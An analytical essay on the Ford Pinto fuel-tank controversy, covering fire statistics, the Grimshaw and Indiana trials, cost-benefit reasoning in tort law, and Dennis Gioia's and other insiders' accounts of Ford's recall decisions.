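A car can have an average safety record overall and still do worse than its rivals in one kind of crash if that kind is rare. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Fires in Traffic Crashes* (1990) puts the fire rate at about three per 1,000 vehicles in police-reported crashes, and considerably higher in fatal crashes. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell, in a passage reproduced on Slashdot, gives Schwartz's figures for 1975 and 1976. Pintos were 1.9 percent of the cars on the road and had 1.9 percent of the fatal fires, but only about 15 percent of fatal fires followed a rear-end collision, and the Pinto's weakness shows up only in those.

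Of roughly 310 deaths a year per million Pintos, fewer than three were from fires after rear-end collisions. In other respects, the car was decent for its size. Tanner, an engineer at the federal contractor Minicars, found in the mid-1970s that the 1974 Pinto gave adequate protection in a frontal impact at 40 miles per hour.

The Pinto's overall death rate can't show that its fuel tank was acceptable, so it helps Ford less than the company's defenders suppose. If people had died in rear-end Pinto fires at ten times the rate for other small cars, about 22 per million instead of 2.74, the overall rate would have risen to about 330, still no worse than the subcompact average. The overall rate does show that a buyer in 1975 would have been mistaken to choose a Beetle instead, but judging whether Ford should have protected the tank requires the rate for rear-end fires.

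That rate is based on few deaths. Ford's production figures imply about 15 million Pinto car-years from 1975 to 1980, so 2.74 per million is about 42 deaths. At the rate for other small cars, there would have been about 34. If the Pinto had been only as dangerous as those cars, chance alone would still have produced 42 or more deaths about one time in ten. In practice this would have happened more often, because one fire can kill several people. In the broader comparison of fatal accidents with fire, the difference between 7.0 and 7.3 is about one accident over two years.

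The comparison is also distorted in two opposite ways. The Beetle had its engine, not its fuel tank, in the back, so including it lowers the rate for other small cars and makes the Pinto look worse. But the Pinto's figures include the improved cars from 1977 onwards and, from late 1978, older cars that dealers had repaired, which makes the original design look safer than it was. Schwartz warned against concluding much from the result. He accepted that the Pinto's record in rear-end fires was somewhat worse than average and that this mattered legally, but he rejected the word "firetrap".

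More years of the same data would not have fully settled the matter, because the government's file covered only fatal accidents. An analyst would need to know how many Pintos and how many Vegas were hit from behind at 20 to 35 miles per hour, and how many of each burned. If a Pinto was hit at 25 mph, its tank held, and everyone got out, the crash was not in the file.

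## What the courts heard and decided

The jury in the Grimshaw case heard almost nothing about how often other small cars burned. A Ford engineer named Kennedy testified that the Pinto had done better than the average car, but admitted that he was relying on a Ford press release. Ford also offered a study of Washington State Patrol accident records, which it said showed that fire was no more likely to injure or kill people in Pintos than in other vehicles. The trial judge excluded it, and Tamura found that reasonable. The study contained few Pinto fires, nobody had checked the officers' reports, and it mixed the first Pintos with the ones Ford had stiffened from 1973. These criticisms are fair, but without the study the jurors judged the tank mainly by crash tests and by what engineers could have built.

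The trial lasted six months and dealt partly with the carburettor. Its float had soaked up so much gasoline that it sank, which flooded the engine and stalled the car on the freeway. Ford defended the fuel tank mainly by arguing that the Galaxie had hit the Pinto too fast for any tank to survive. On appeal, Ford conceded that it would owe compensation whatever the collision speed if a carburettor defect had caused the stall. The speed still mattered for the punitive damages, which depended entirely on the fuel system.

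Gary Schwartz, who read the trial record, found a great deal of evidence on both sides about how fast the Galaxie was going when it hit the Pinto. He also found that Grimshaw's lawyers accepted that even the best fuel system of the time would have failed at 50 miles per hour. In that case, the punitive award makes sense only if the jurors believed the Galaxie had braked to well below that speed.

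### What reached the managers

Ford's engineers approved their own parts of the Pinto and passed them to their supervisors, who passed them higher. The last to approve were two vice presidents, Robert Alexander and Harold MacDonald, and then Lee Iacocca. According to Tamura, the crash test results went up the same chain.

The main witness on this was Harley Copp, the former executive who had run the crash tests. He testified that top management knew the tank could rupture at low speed, knew that repairs would be cheap, and went ahead to save money. He also described talking to two senior engineers, one in late 1968 or early 1969 and the other later. He said both were worried about the fuel system and complained that management would not change the design if it cost money.

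Copp said Ford had forced him into early retirement in 1976 because he spoke out about safety. Ford said he had missed work without explanation and performed badly. Ford's attempt to prove this allowed Grimshaw's lawyers to present evidence about the rest of Copp's career, including his Senate testimony about the dangers of the Chevrolet Corvair and his part in exposing what he called fraud in Ford's emissions reports. The judge did not let Ford's lawyers question Copp under oath before he took the stand, ruling that they had asked too late.

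Other evidence supported Copp's account of what the managers knew. Kennedy, who took over the crash tests from him, admitted that the results had gone to his superiors. In a report dated 23 September 1970, twelve days after the Pinto went on sale, Ford's chassis designers called it the car line "with most difficulty in achieving compliance" with the fixed-barrier tests the government had proposed the month before. They wrote that those tests would probably require Ford to move fuel tanks to a protected place, such as above the rear axle, and that Ford had no plans to do so.

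Copp's account of why Ford went ahead had less support. Evidence that Ford knew about a weakness did not by itself show that it left the weakness alone to save money. For that motive, the jury had Copp's word, the conversations he reported, and whatever it could infer from Ford's papers on costs.

### The price of a stronger tank

Tamura listed the changes that the evidence, read in Grimshaw's favour, showed to be available.

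| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Smooth differential housing, without exposed bolts | $2.10 |
| Shield between the differential housing and the tank | $2.35 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Lengthwise side members | $2.40 |
| Cross members | $1.80 |
| One "flak suit", a shock-absorbing cover for the tank | $4.00 |
| Tank within a tank, placed over the axle | $5.08 to $5.79 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
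| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| Tank over the axle with a protective barrier | $9.95 |

For $15.30, Ford could have fitted the side and cross members, the smooth housing and the stronger bumper, and added the crush space. That car would have withstood a blow from a Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles per hour. With a shield, a bladder or a double tank as well, it would have survived at 40 to 45, and with the tank over the axle, at 50 or more. (The last figure is hard to reconcile with what Schwartz found Grimshaw's lawyers saying about 50-mile-per-hour collisions.)

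Without the extra crush space, the package costs $8.90. This is the "$9" of improvements that Schwartz thought it plausible Ford had refused because of their cost. He was more cautious about the bladder and the double tank, which no carmaker had yet put into production. Witnesses disagreed about whether a bladder was feasible in the early 1970s, and the jury gave a general verdict, so nobody can tell which witnesses it believed.

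Some of the prices came from studies of other cars. In the "Chiara memorandum" of February 1971, the estimated cost was about $10 for a shielded tank over the axle and about $5 for a double tank, but these estimates were for a larger Ford planned for four years later. Copp testified that the figures applied equally to the Pinto. Tamura did not indicate whether any of the prices included changes to tooling, which would have mattered a good deal in a car designed so quickly.

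### The report that recommended waiting

The most damaging paper was exhibit 125, the "Fuel System Integrity Program Financial Review". Ford engineers presented it in April 1971 at a product review meeting that MacDonald chaired. They had assumed that, to pass a rear-end test with a moving barrier at 30 miles per hour, Ford would have to put the tank over the axle in all its cars from 1974. After seven more crash tests, they thought this was probably unnecessary and that a stronger rear structure might be enough, perhaps with flak suits or a bladder, at $4 to $8 a car.

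The engineers recommended delaying the flak suits and bladders until 1976. Tamura gave the saving as $20.9 million in the main text of the opinion, but the figure is $10.9 million in the passage of the report he quoted in a footnote, so one figure is presumably an error. The saving was for nearly all of Ford's car lines, not just the Pinto. The engineers also hoped that further work would make the parts cheaper or unnecessary.

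Tamura thought the jury could reasonably infer that management knew it could make the Pinto's fuel system safe for $4 to $8 a car and put off doing so to increase profits. That inference is reasonable, but the report can't explain the Pinto's original design, because Ford had already been building the car for eight months by then. The choice in the report was between fitting the parts in 1974 and fitting them in 1976. Ford built the Grays' car in October 1971, so it would have had no flak suit even if MacDonald's meeting had rejected the delay.

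The report is better evidence of how Ford set its priorities. The passages in the opinion cover the cost of the parts and when a regulation might require them. They contain no estimate of how many people would burn in the meantime or dollar value for a death.

### A memo the jury did not see

The jury did not have Ford's 1973 analysis, the Grush-Saunby report, because the trial judge had excluded it. But one of Grimshaw's lawyers told the jurors in closing that, according to Copp, Ford did cost-benefit analyses and there was "plenty of documentation for it". Ford complained on appeal that the documentation Copp had meant was the excluded report. Tamura did not dispute this, but answered that other papers showed Ford delaying safety features because of their cost, and that the trial judge had allowed Copp to say that Ford weighed "life and limb" against savings and profits.

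At trial, the jurors heard that Ford had weighed lives against money, but they never saw the table that listed $200,000 for each burn death. Some may have read about it, since Mother Jones published it at about the time the trial began. Accounts that say the memo itself shocked the jury into awarding $125 million are wrong about the evidence.

### From $125 million to $3.5 million

The jury awarded Grimshaw $2,841,000 in compensation and Lilly Gray's family $659,680. The judge then subtracted what other defendants had already paid them in settlements, leaving $2,516,000 and $559,680. Published figures differ because some give the amounts before this subtraction and others give the amounts after it.

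Lilly Gray's family received no punitive damages because California did not allow heirs to claim them for wrongful death. The representative of her estate could have claimed them, because she had lived for three days after the crash. The whole punitive award was therefore for Grimshaw's injuries.

The trial judge thought exhibit 125 might provide a rational basis for a sum as large as $125 million, though he was careful not to say that the jury had used it or that the amount was justified. He was troubled that the award was 44 times Grimshaw's compensation. He called $3.5 million "fair and reasonable" and told Grimshaw to accept it or face a new trial on the punitive damages. Grimshaw appealed to restore the original award, and Ford appealed to overturn the reduced one.

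Ford argued that punitive damages required malice, which it defined as wanting to hurt someone. Tamura replied that California courts had long counted "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury as malice. He also gave a practical reason for applying this standard to manufacturers. A company that only has to compensate the people it injures may find that cheaper than repairing the product. Punitive damages remove that option by making the total large and unpredictable.

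Ford pointed out that the maximum federal penalty for breaking car safety standards was $1,000 a vehicle, up to $800,000 for a related series of violations, and that some California fines were only $50. Tamura took this as a reason for a large award, because the official penalties were too small to deter anyone. He compared the $3.5 million award with Ford's net worth of $7.7 billion and its 1976 profit of $983 million, but misplaced the decimal points and gave percentages about a tenth of the correct ones. Even when calculated correctly, the award was only about 0.045 percent of Ford's net worth and 0.36 percent of its annual profit, or about one day's profit.

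### Being punished for weighing the cost

Courts have long weighed the burden of a precaution against the harm it might prevent. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of this test in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Under his formula, a person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

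Ford's own figures allow a rough application to the Pinto. Ford found 2.74 deaths a year per million Pintos in rear-end collisions with fire, or about 27 per million cars over ten years. Suppose that as many people again survived with serious burns. At the values in the 1973 analysis, $200,000 for a death and $67,000 for a burn injury, the harm comes to about $7.30 a car. The $8.90 package would fail Hand's test even if it prevented all of it. At $737,000 a death, a rough 1972 equivalent of the value that regulators use today, the harm is about $22 a car, and the package passes if it prevents two-fifths of it. (The death rate includes later, improved Pintos, so the early cars may have done worse.)

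The 1978 California decision *Barker v. Lull Engineering* set out two tests for defective design. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It is also defective if its design caused the injury and the manufacturer can't prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, a jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost. This test is close to Hand's formula, except that the manufacturer has the burden of proof.

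Ford asked for an instruction that included these factors, but the judge refused, so the jurors heard only the consumer's test. Tamura explained that *Barker* was decided when the trial was nearly over, and that the *Barker* court had devised the second test mainly to help injured people. Ford's instruction also left out the manufacturer's burden of proof. It invited the jury to compare the Pinto with the average car, which is irrelevant to strict liability, the rule that a maker pays for a defect even if it was not careless. The third judge, Kaufman, agreed with the result but did not join this part of the opinion.

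Ford asked that the jury weigh the risk of the Pinto's design against the cost of a safer one, but the judge refused. The appeal court then upheld the punishment, partly because of evidence that Ford had delayed repairs by "engaging in a cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

Schwartz considered the law incoherent on this point. It accepts a design whose benefits outweigh its risks, and a manufacturer can hardly know whether a design meets that test without comparing the two. But if someone is later injured, a lawyer can use the comparison to show that the company knew people would be hurt and carried on, so a company that never made the comparison would be harder to punish.

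The usual answer is that the law punishes conscious disregard of a serious danger, and a calculation is only one way of proving it. This answer has some merit. Hand's formula counts the victim's whole loss, while Copp described Ford weighing lives against its own savings. A company that leaves out most of the harm to other people can't claim to have followed Hand's formula. And if an honest comparison showed that a part was worth fitting, knowingly leaving it off is worse than never having considered it.

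The answer is weaker when an honest comparison favours leaving the part off. Suppose a carmaker finds that a $20 part would prevent $5 worth of harm per car, records its decision not to fit it, and someone is later burned in a car without it. The company was not negligent by Hand's formula, but a jury may still decide that the car was less safe than buyers expected. The record then shows that the company knew some of those buyers would be hurt.

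Ford made a similar objection to the jury instruction on malice. The judge had told the jurors that they could infer malice if Ford acted in conscious disregard of the "possible results", and Ford argued that this would condemn almost every design decision, since a safer design is almost always possible. Tamura agreed that the word should have been "probable" but thought the mistake had done no harm, because Grimshaw's lawyers had argued that injury was virtually certain and the judge had told the jurors that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car.

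But the word "probable" doesn't solve the problem for a product that sells in the millions. At three deaths a year per million cars, the risk to each driver is tiny, but the manufacturer can be close to certain that someone will die. Whether the company disregarded the danger therefore has to depend on whether it had a good enough reason to accept it. The jurors knew that Ford didn't have to build the safest possible car, but in deciding whether the Pinto was defective, their only guide to how safe it had to be was what an ordinary buyer would expect.

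### The criminal trial in Indiana

The reason did matter under Indiana's criminal law, which defined recklessness as "plain, conscious, and unjustifiable disregard" of possible harm. The disregard also had to be a substantial departure from acceptable standards of conduct. Prosecutors had to prove this beyond reasonable doubt. In California, Grimshaw had needed only to show that malice was more likely than not.

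The jury in Winamac also decided a narrower question than most accounts suggest. The part of the law the prosecution relied on had taken effect on 1 July 1978, so Ford could not be convicted of designing a bad car years earlier. The prosecutors had to show that Ford was reckless in failing to warn owners or repair their cars in the 41 days before the girls died on 10 August. Ford had agreed to the recall in June and was still having the parts made. The judge excluded most of the internal papers the prosecutors wanted to use.

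James Neal, who had prosecuted Watergate defendants, led Ford's defence. He argued that the girls' car was stopped when the van hit it at about 50 miles per hour. The prosecutors said the car was moving and the difference in speed was much smaller. Hospital workers testified for Ford that the driver told them before she died that she had stopped. Neal then showed the jury films of crash tests in which vans hit Pintos and competing cars at about 50 miles per hour, and the competing cars also leaked badly.

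Like the insurers' crash tests, the films could not show how the Pinto compared with its rivals at lower speeds. But they were the right evidence if the jury believed Neal about the speed, because they suggested that the girls would have been no safer in another small car. They were also evidence of other carmakers' practice, which was plainly relevant to whether Ford had departed from acceptable standards. The jurors deliberated for four days and acquitted.

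A conviction would have cost Ford at most $30,000 in fines, less than a hundredth of what it had to pay Grimshaw in punitive damages. The harm to its reputation and its position in other lawsuits would have been far greater.

The two cases are easy to confuse. A teaching sheet from AGSM, an Australian business school, calls the Indiana charge "wrongful death", which is a family's claim for money and not a crime. It says the judge told the jurors to convict if Ford had been indifferent to the Pinto's dangers, which leaves out most of the legal definition. The Grimshaw jury gave its verdict two years before the Indiana acquittal, but the sheet presents the Grimshaw case as if it went against Ford in spite of that acquittal.

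### How much blame the verdicts support

John Danley's article on the Pinto distinguishes legal liability from moral blame. The distinction matters here because the $2.5 million in compensation does not by itself show that Ford behaved badly. Under strict liability, the jury judges the product rather than the people who made it, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still have to pay. The jury in this case could also have awarded compensation because of the carburettor.

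After hearing evidence for six months, the jury awarded punitive damages because it found that Ford had knowingly disregarded its customers' safety. That finding deserves some weight, but less than the language of the appeal opinion suggests. Tamura called the conduct of Ford's management "reprehensible in the extreme", but he had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Grimshaw. The jurors had also heard almost nothing about how the Pinto compared with other cars on the road.

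The acquittal supports Ford's defenders even less. Prosecutors failed to prove that Ford was reckless during a 41-day period in the summer of 1978, and the jury did not decide what Iacocca, Alexander and MacDonald should have done in 1970.

So neither trial settled Danley's question about the standard. Ford broke no federal rule on rear-end crashes because none existed. The Pinto's record in most kinds of accident was ordinary compared with its competitors', but according to Tamura it had less crush space than any other American car. If the standard is whether a repair was worth its cost, the answer for the $8.90 package depends on the value assigned to a life.

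The case against Ford is stronger for the cheapest items on the list. At the low values used in the 1973 analysis, the $2.35 shield would have been worth fitting if it prevented about a third of the deaths and burns in rear-end Pinto fires. Nobody has shown that it would have, but in 1978 Ford relied on a shield and a longer filler pipe to make the recalled cars safer. On these figures, an honest cost-benefit analysis of the Pinto's tank might have justified fitting the shield in 1970. There is no cost-benefit analysis of that tank in the 1973 analysis or in the documents in the appeal opinion.

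## What people inside Ford said afterwards

Ford's papers from the early 1970s contain many crash speeds and prices, but little about how their readers judged the danger. As Ford's recall coordinator, Dennis Gioia twice voted against recalling the Pinto. He later became a professor of management, and in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992) he tried to describe how he had judged the danger and why he had voted that way.

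### A hundred recalls at once

Gioia had a degree in engineering science and an MBA. He had also demonstrated against the Vietnam War, worn his hair long, and criticised business in his business classes. When he joined Ford in 1972, he told puzzled friends that he could change the company more effectively from the inside. By the summer of 1973 he had cut his hair and become Field Recall Coordinator, at the age of 26.

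Gioia inherited about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety. One covered the front wheels of 12 heavy trucks, and another covered the power steering pumps of millions of cars. He also used reports from Ford's field engineers to keep files on faults that might lead to future recalls. He called the job the busiest he ever had. He sometimes mixed up the facts of different cases, and a colleague said the office had time only to "put out the big fires and spit on the little ones".

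To identify serious cases, Gioia looked for frequent faults or causes he could trace. The Pinto reports showed neither. A field representative wrote of cars "lighting up" in rear-end accidents, but there were very few such reports, and no part had obviously failed. One report came with photographs of a burned-out Pinto in which several people had died. It disturbed Gioia, but he filed it with the rest. He said on *The Halo Effect*, a Hidden Brain podcast episode about hindsight, that one engineer had spent a whole day on a burned Pinto and found nothing wrong except that it was a "tin can". The damage seemed to be what anyone would expect when a big car hit a little one.

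Later Gioia saw a burned Pinto under a tarpaulin at a depot where Ford inspected failed parts and wrecked vehicles. Some staff called the depot the Chamber of Horrors. The car's paint and upholstery had burned away, and the glass and steering wheel had melted. He had only five reports of rear-end fires, but he was so revolted that he put the Pinto forward for a vote anyway. His colleagues wondered why he had bothered. All five members of the office, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall. They did not yet know about the crash tests Ford had run before production.

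Gioia told Hidden Brain that he walked into his office one day in 1974 and found a 1970 engineering report lying face down on his desk. He never discovered who had left it. According to the report, studs on the rear axle could puncture the fuel tank. Ford had taken the axle from the European Capri, where the studs held suspension arms, and had left the studs on even though the Pinto had no such arms. Gioia called the executive committee that decided on recalls and told its members to get ready for a big one.

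Ford then bought some competing cars with a similar layout and crash-tested them. On average their tanks ruptured at about 27.5 miles per hour, while the Pinto's ruptured at about 25. The recall office met again, and Gioia again voted against a recall. He wrote in 1992 that by the time of that vote there was even stronger evidence "that people were probably going to die in this car".

### Thirty million dollars for 2.5 miles per hour

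Gioia now describes the choice in 1974 as whether to spend $30 million for 2.5 miles per hour. That description makes a recall sound absurd and understates what a repair might have achieved. The rival cars' tanks withstood about a fifth more crushing energy than the Pinto's, and a repair could have gone beyond the rivals' average. Gioia added that the difference was not statistically significant, but with only a handful of crashed cars, even an important difference might not have been significant.

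The comparison could show whether the Pinto was unusual but not how many people a recall would save, and neither of Gioia's accounts mentions anyone trying to estimate that. Ford had built about 1.3 million Pintos by the end of 1973 and 1.9 million by the end of 1974, so $30 million was between $16 and $23 a car. Ford's later figure for the death rate implies that rear-end fires would do between about $7.30 and $22 of harm per car over ten years, depending on the value given to a life. A recall could have prevented only part of that harm, since many of the cars were already a few years old.

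So an honest cost-benefit analysis might well have supported the vote, unless the early cars burned much more often than the later average. This fits poorly with the conventional account, in which calculation was the corrupting influence. The recall office seems to have decided using a price and a speed, with no figure for the people in the cars.

### How a script works

Gioia considered whether his principles had been a pose, he had feared for his job, he had made a private version of Ford's cost-benefit calculation, or the company had changed him instead of the other way round. He thought his conduct was better explained by a *script*, a learned pattern by which a person recognises a situation and knows what to do in it. Psychologists had developed the idea in the 1970s, and Gioia had spent years applying it to organisations.

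A script develops as someone handles hundreds of similar cases and forms a prototype, or template of the typical case. When a new case roughly matches the prototype, the person follows the usual procedure without much thought and fills in any missing information with what they expect from a typical case. Details that do not fit may make the case memorable, but more often they go unnoticed. Working this way saves a great deal of effort, and nobody could have run a hundred recall campaigns by treating each report as new.

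Gioia recognized a potential recall case by a broken part with a traceable cause, or by a large number of similar failures. The Pinto reports instead fit his pattern for an ordinary accident in which a small car fares badly. He had seen that pattern hundreds of times and had learned to file such reports and move on.

Gioia's feelings might have interrupted the routine, but the job had also trained him to suppress them. At first he lay awake wondering whether he had left some stranger in danger. After some months he stopped worrying in this way, and he came to handle every safety case with detachment. Some psychologists held that emotion is the first thing a person recalls when a familiar pattern comes to mind. Gioia concluded that people whose work requires them to control their feelings may have patterns with almost no emotion in them. The burned car at the depot affected him, but only briefly.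 At the meeting he had to explain himself to people who had not seen it, and he came to accept their criteria.

He also had to explain what had happened to the principles he brought to Ford. He believed they were real, but he had never had to act on them in a job and had no script for it. He quickly learned Ford's script, which was specific, shared by everyone around him and used every day, but had no step for asking whether a decision was right. Before he joined, he would have said that Ford had a duty to recall the car, and he has taught that view since. While he worked there, he saw no strong duty and, as far as he remembers, no particular ethical issue.

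Gioia thought many people never recognise that they face an ethical dilemma, whereas most models in business ethics begin with a person who has recognised one and then reasons about it well or badly. He therefore expected little from codes of ethics, which are usually too general to come to mind during a particular task. He preferred training that interrupts a familiar sequence of work so that the trainee has to stop and think about it.

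### Where the theory fits

Scripts explain Gioia's handling of the early reports rather well. At the rate Ford later calculated for 1975 to 1980, about five people would have died in rear-end Pinto fires by the end of 1973. This is only a rough estimate because the rate comes from later years, but it makes the small number of reports Gioia had, five, believable. Some of them may have described crashes that people survived, and he may never have heard about other crashes.

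NHTSA's staff did not share Gioia's script, but the agency also found too little evidence to act and turned down the Center for Auto Safety's April 1974 petition. Gioia's article does not mention the petition, although he was coordinating Ford's recalls at the time.

The theory fits the 1974 vote much less well. By then Gioia had a report that explained how the tank failed, he had warned the executive committee, and Ford had crashed other companies' cars to see how the Pinto compared. He and his colleagues were no longer filing papers without much thought. Gioia answers that people can think hard and still use the categories they have learned. That is true, but it makes the theory difficult to test. The theory would explain his failure to notice the fires, his sudden alarm at the depot, and his decision to drop the matter after a discussion, but it could have explained a vote for a recall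 just as easily.

His description of the job also contains a moral argument. He wrote that on moral grounds he could have recommended most of the vehicles on his safety list for recall, at the risk of earning a reputation as a "bleeding heart". On practical grounds, he thought that drivers accept some risk and that Ford could not recall every car with a potential fault and stay in business. He seems to have settled the moral question for recalls in general and not reconsidered it for the Pinto.

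### A witness who changed his mind

After leaving Ford in 1975, Gioia turned his experience into a case for his MBA students, who questioned him about it. Some understood his votes, while others were angry that he had not lived up to what he taught them. For several years he remained convinced he had decided correctly. By 1992 he thought he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. He considered his conduct legal and probably ethical by the professional standards of the time, but doubted that it was moral by the standard of his own conscience.

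He later became less sure of this. In a 2019 voice memo for Hidden Brain, he said he was still "of two minds" about his votes. When the presenter, Shankar Vedantam, asked whether he would vote differently with more experience but without knowing how things turned out, he said he didn't know. In Malcolm Gladwell's 2015 New Yorker article *The engineer's lament*, he caught himself talking about Ford's recalls in the present tense and saying "we", forty years after he had left.

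The two fullest versions of his story differ in several places.

| | 1992 article | Hidden Brain interview |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed for a recall | Frequent failures or a traceable cause | A traceable cause and a pattern, with at least 20 cases |
| How the office learned of the crash tests | They became known within Ford | Someone left a report on his desk |
| The Pinto's rivals | Slightly better, with no speeds given | Tanks failed at 27.5 mph, against 25 |
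| Cost of a recall | Not given | $30 million |
| His verdict | He should have tried to remove the cars | He does not know |

Most of these differences are extra details, which could be accurate memories or the result of telling the story many times. The difference between "or" and "and" matters more. Under the rule as stated in 1992, a traceable cause was enough, and the 1970 report had supplied one. The campaign for the 12 heavy trucks suggests that the 1992 version is right, since 12 trucks could hardly have produced 20 failures. If so, the Pinto had met the office's usual standard by the second vote, but it failed an additional test, the comparison with other cars.

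Under the later version, the rule itself deserves criticism. At Ford's rate, rear-end fires would not have killed 20 people until late 1976. Cases with survivors would have raised the total faster, but waiting for 20 reports is a poor way to find a rare failure that kills. Vedantam's other guest, the sociologist Duncan Watts, warned that people who know how a story ended tend to judge every earlier step by that ending. His warning is a fair defense of Gioia, who could not have known about the girls in Indiana, but anyone in 1973 could have asked how many people would die before the rule led to a recall.

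Gioia also wrote his account about eighteen years after the events and had a personal stake in it. He was a specialist explaining his own conduct with his own theory, and he admitted that the account might look self-serving. Neither version quotes minutes of the meetings or anyone else who attended them. Gioia also told Hidden Brain that the government required a rear-impact test at 31 miles per hour, but no such requirement applied to the Pinto at the time.

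In his favour, he volunteered facts that damage him, including how he voted, which few people outside Ford would have known. He also owned a Pinto the whole time he was dealing with the fires, and sold it to his sister. This is strong evidence that he did not think the car was exceptionally dangerous, because otherwise he would have knowingly put his own family at risk.

### No witness to the memo

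Gioia's article repeats the conventional account of the Pinto's design. Drawing on Mark Dowie's article, he wrote that Ford rejected an $11 change to the tank partly because of a cost-benefit analysis, and he gave the familiar figures. He said the analysis covered vehicles with the tank behind the axle, but it was about rollovers in every maker's vehicles. He also said it came out in court, but the judge in the Grimshaw case had excluded it.

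Gioia joined Ford two years after the Pinto went on sale, so he could not have seen how its designers chose the tank. He was at Ford in 1973, when Grush and Saunby wrote their report, but he claimed no knowledge of it from that time and relied on the magazine for its contents. Readers could easily miss this and take his account as first-hand confirmation.

That is weak evidence against the claim that the 1973 analysis kept Ford from repairing cars it had already sold. If managers had used the analysis this way, the recall coordinator would have been one of the more likely people to see it. In his account of the two votes, he mentions criteria, crash speeds and the cost of a recall, but no dollar value for a life.

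### Departments instead of a decision

Matthew Lee and David Ermann looked for an explanation in the organisation rather than in one person's mind. In their account, the departments that produced the Pinto through their routine work were following the habits of the car industry, under a regulator that had not settled on a rule.

Gioia's story illustrates this separation. Ford had crash test results in 1970, but the office that decided whether to recommend a recall did not see them until 1974. If an anonymous colleague did deliver them by leaving a report on a desk, Ford had no regular way of getting them there. The test engineers were trying to develop a test procedure when the first production Pintos leaked, and the safety analysts were arguing with the government about rollovers. People in any of these groups could do careful work without having to decide whether the Pinto was safe enough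 to sell.

The network in Lee and Ermann's subtitle extended beyond Ford. Other American makers also put the tank behind the axle, and their engineers shared the belief that small cars were dangerous because they were small. Lee and Ermann also treated NHTSA as part of the story. After the Mother Jones article, the agency had to investigate under public scrutiny. Courts and the executive branch were also limiting what it could do about car safety in general, so it had its own reasons to want to prove a defect.

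Lee and Ermann called the usual story of the Pinto a flawed "landmark narrative", a sociological term for a case that comes to define a whole social problem. The Pinto became the standard proof that corporations behave amorally. Similarly, a scandal at the Bank of Boston over breaches of cash-reporting rules became synonymous with money laundering and helped officials justify new policies. Without denying that people had burned, Lee and Ermann objected that the Pinto story concentrated on a few decision-makers in one company and left out the organisation, the industry and the law around them.

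Scholars of regulation use the term "amoral calculator" for the standard picture of a company that breaks a rule whenever it expects to gain more than it will lose. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist best known for her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, questioned this picture in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. She accepted that it might be accurate in many cases, but argued that researchers had collected very little evidence about how people inside organisations decide to break rules, so regulators who relied on punishment were acting on an assumption nobody had tested. A larger penalty can change the result of a calculation, but it has less direct effect on people who don't weigh gains against losses. Ford broke no rule on rear-end crashes, but the same lack of evidence affects arguments about its motives.

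The explanation by routine also has weaknesses. Lee and Ermann's interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and those who had worked at Ford had good reason to prefer an explanation that blamed no one. Lee and Ermann also found no sign of alarm in the reports on the leaking Pintos, but engineers may not put their alarm in writing, and by 1973 Ford's legal office had forbidden staff to use even the word "problem" in public.

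A bigger problem with this explanation is that the departments shared managers. The crash results went up to the vice presidents Robert Alexander and Harold MacDonald, and MacDonald chaired the 1971 meeting where engineers presented test results and prices together. The separation between departments can explain why an engineer or a recall coordinator saw only some of the information, but it does less to explain what MacDonald did with the information that reached him.

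### The insiders who said managers knew

Harley Copp, the retired executive who testified for Grimshaw, said those managers understood the danger and went ahead to save money. He had been much closer to the design than Gioia, though his departure from Ford gave him a grievance.

Mother Jones made a similar charge using leaked papers. It said they showed that Ford had crash-tested the Pinto more than 40 times at a secret site, and that the tank had ruptured in every test above 25 miles per hour unless engineers had specially altered the car. Gioia gave the same speed when he described the Pinto of 1974 to Hidden Brain, but he had read the article long before. The magazine added that Ford officials had denied under oath that the company had crash-tested the Pinto at all. If that is accurate, somebody at Ford had realised by then that the results were damaging, but it does not show what the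 designers thought of them in 1970. Gioia wrote that most of the conduct the press condemned was stonewalling that took place after he left Ford.

Epstein reports that MacDonald's father had died after falling asleep at the wheel of a Ford Model A. That car carried its fuel directly in front of the driver. At the criminal trial in Indiana, MacDonald testified that the most important thing in fuel tank safety was to keep the tank as far as possible from the passengers, particularly because of side collisions. On that view, the critics' preferred position over the axle was more dangerous because it put the tank closer to the people inside.

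He was a highly paid executive defending his own work, but his belief was not eccentric, since engineers at Ford disagreed about whether the tank was safer over the axle. But his argument covers only the tank's position. Someone who sincerely wanted the tank at the back could still have fitted a $2.35 shield or a smooth axle housing.

### Unseen, normal or accepted

Copp and Gioia can both be right, because they were talking about different people at different times. The phrase "Ford knew" also does not distinguish between three states of mind. Someone may not see that a car has a particular danger. They may see it but regard it as normal for a small car, so that it seems to need no decision. Or they may recognise that they could reduce the danger and knowingly go ahead without doing so.

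The best evidence that people at Ford did not see the danger comes from the recall office before 1974. Gioia had only a handful of reports and no crash tests, and he owned a Pinto himself. Ford's chairman, Henry Ford II, also bought a 1971 Pinto hatchback, though a chairman has other reasons to be seen in his company's new car. We can't infer much from either man's choice about the engineers who had seen the danger when they watched the prototypes leak.

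Those engineers may well have regarded it as normal, as many people seem to have done. The clearest example is the field engineer's "tin can" remark, since he looked at a burned car and saw only what happens when a big car hits a small one. At the Indiana trial, a former head of NHTSA testified for Ford that the Pinto was no more or less safe than other cars in its class. The lack of alarm in the 1970 test reports is also consistent with this belief. But the belief was partly a guess, because when Ford designed the car, and when Gioia voted, there was no national file they could use to compare fire deaths in Pintos and Vegas. Even if the Pinto was average for a small car, the average small car might still have needed a better tank.

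In April 1971, engineers presented MacDonald with a review that advised delaying the flak suits and bladders. This review comes closest to written proof of knowing acceptance. A defender can reply that the engineers were planning how to comply with a future regulation and may never have thought of the delay as a decision about people. That would make the delay a matter of routine, as Lee and Ermann say, but the managers in the room still knew that the fuel systems could be stronger and what the stronger parts would cost.

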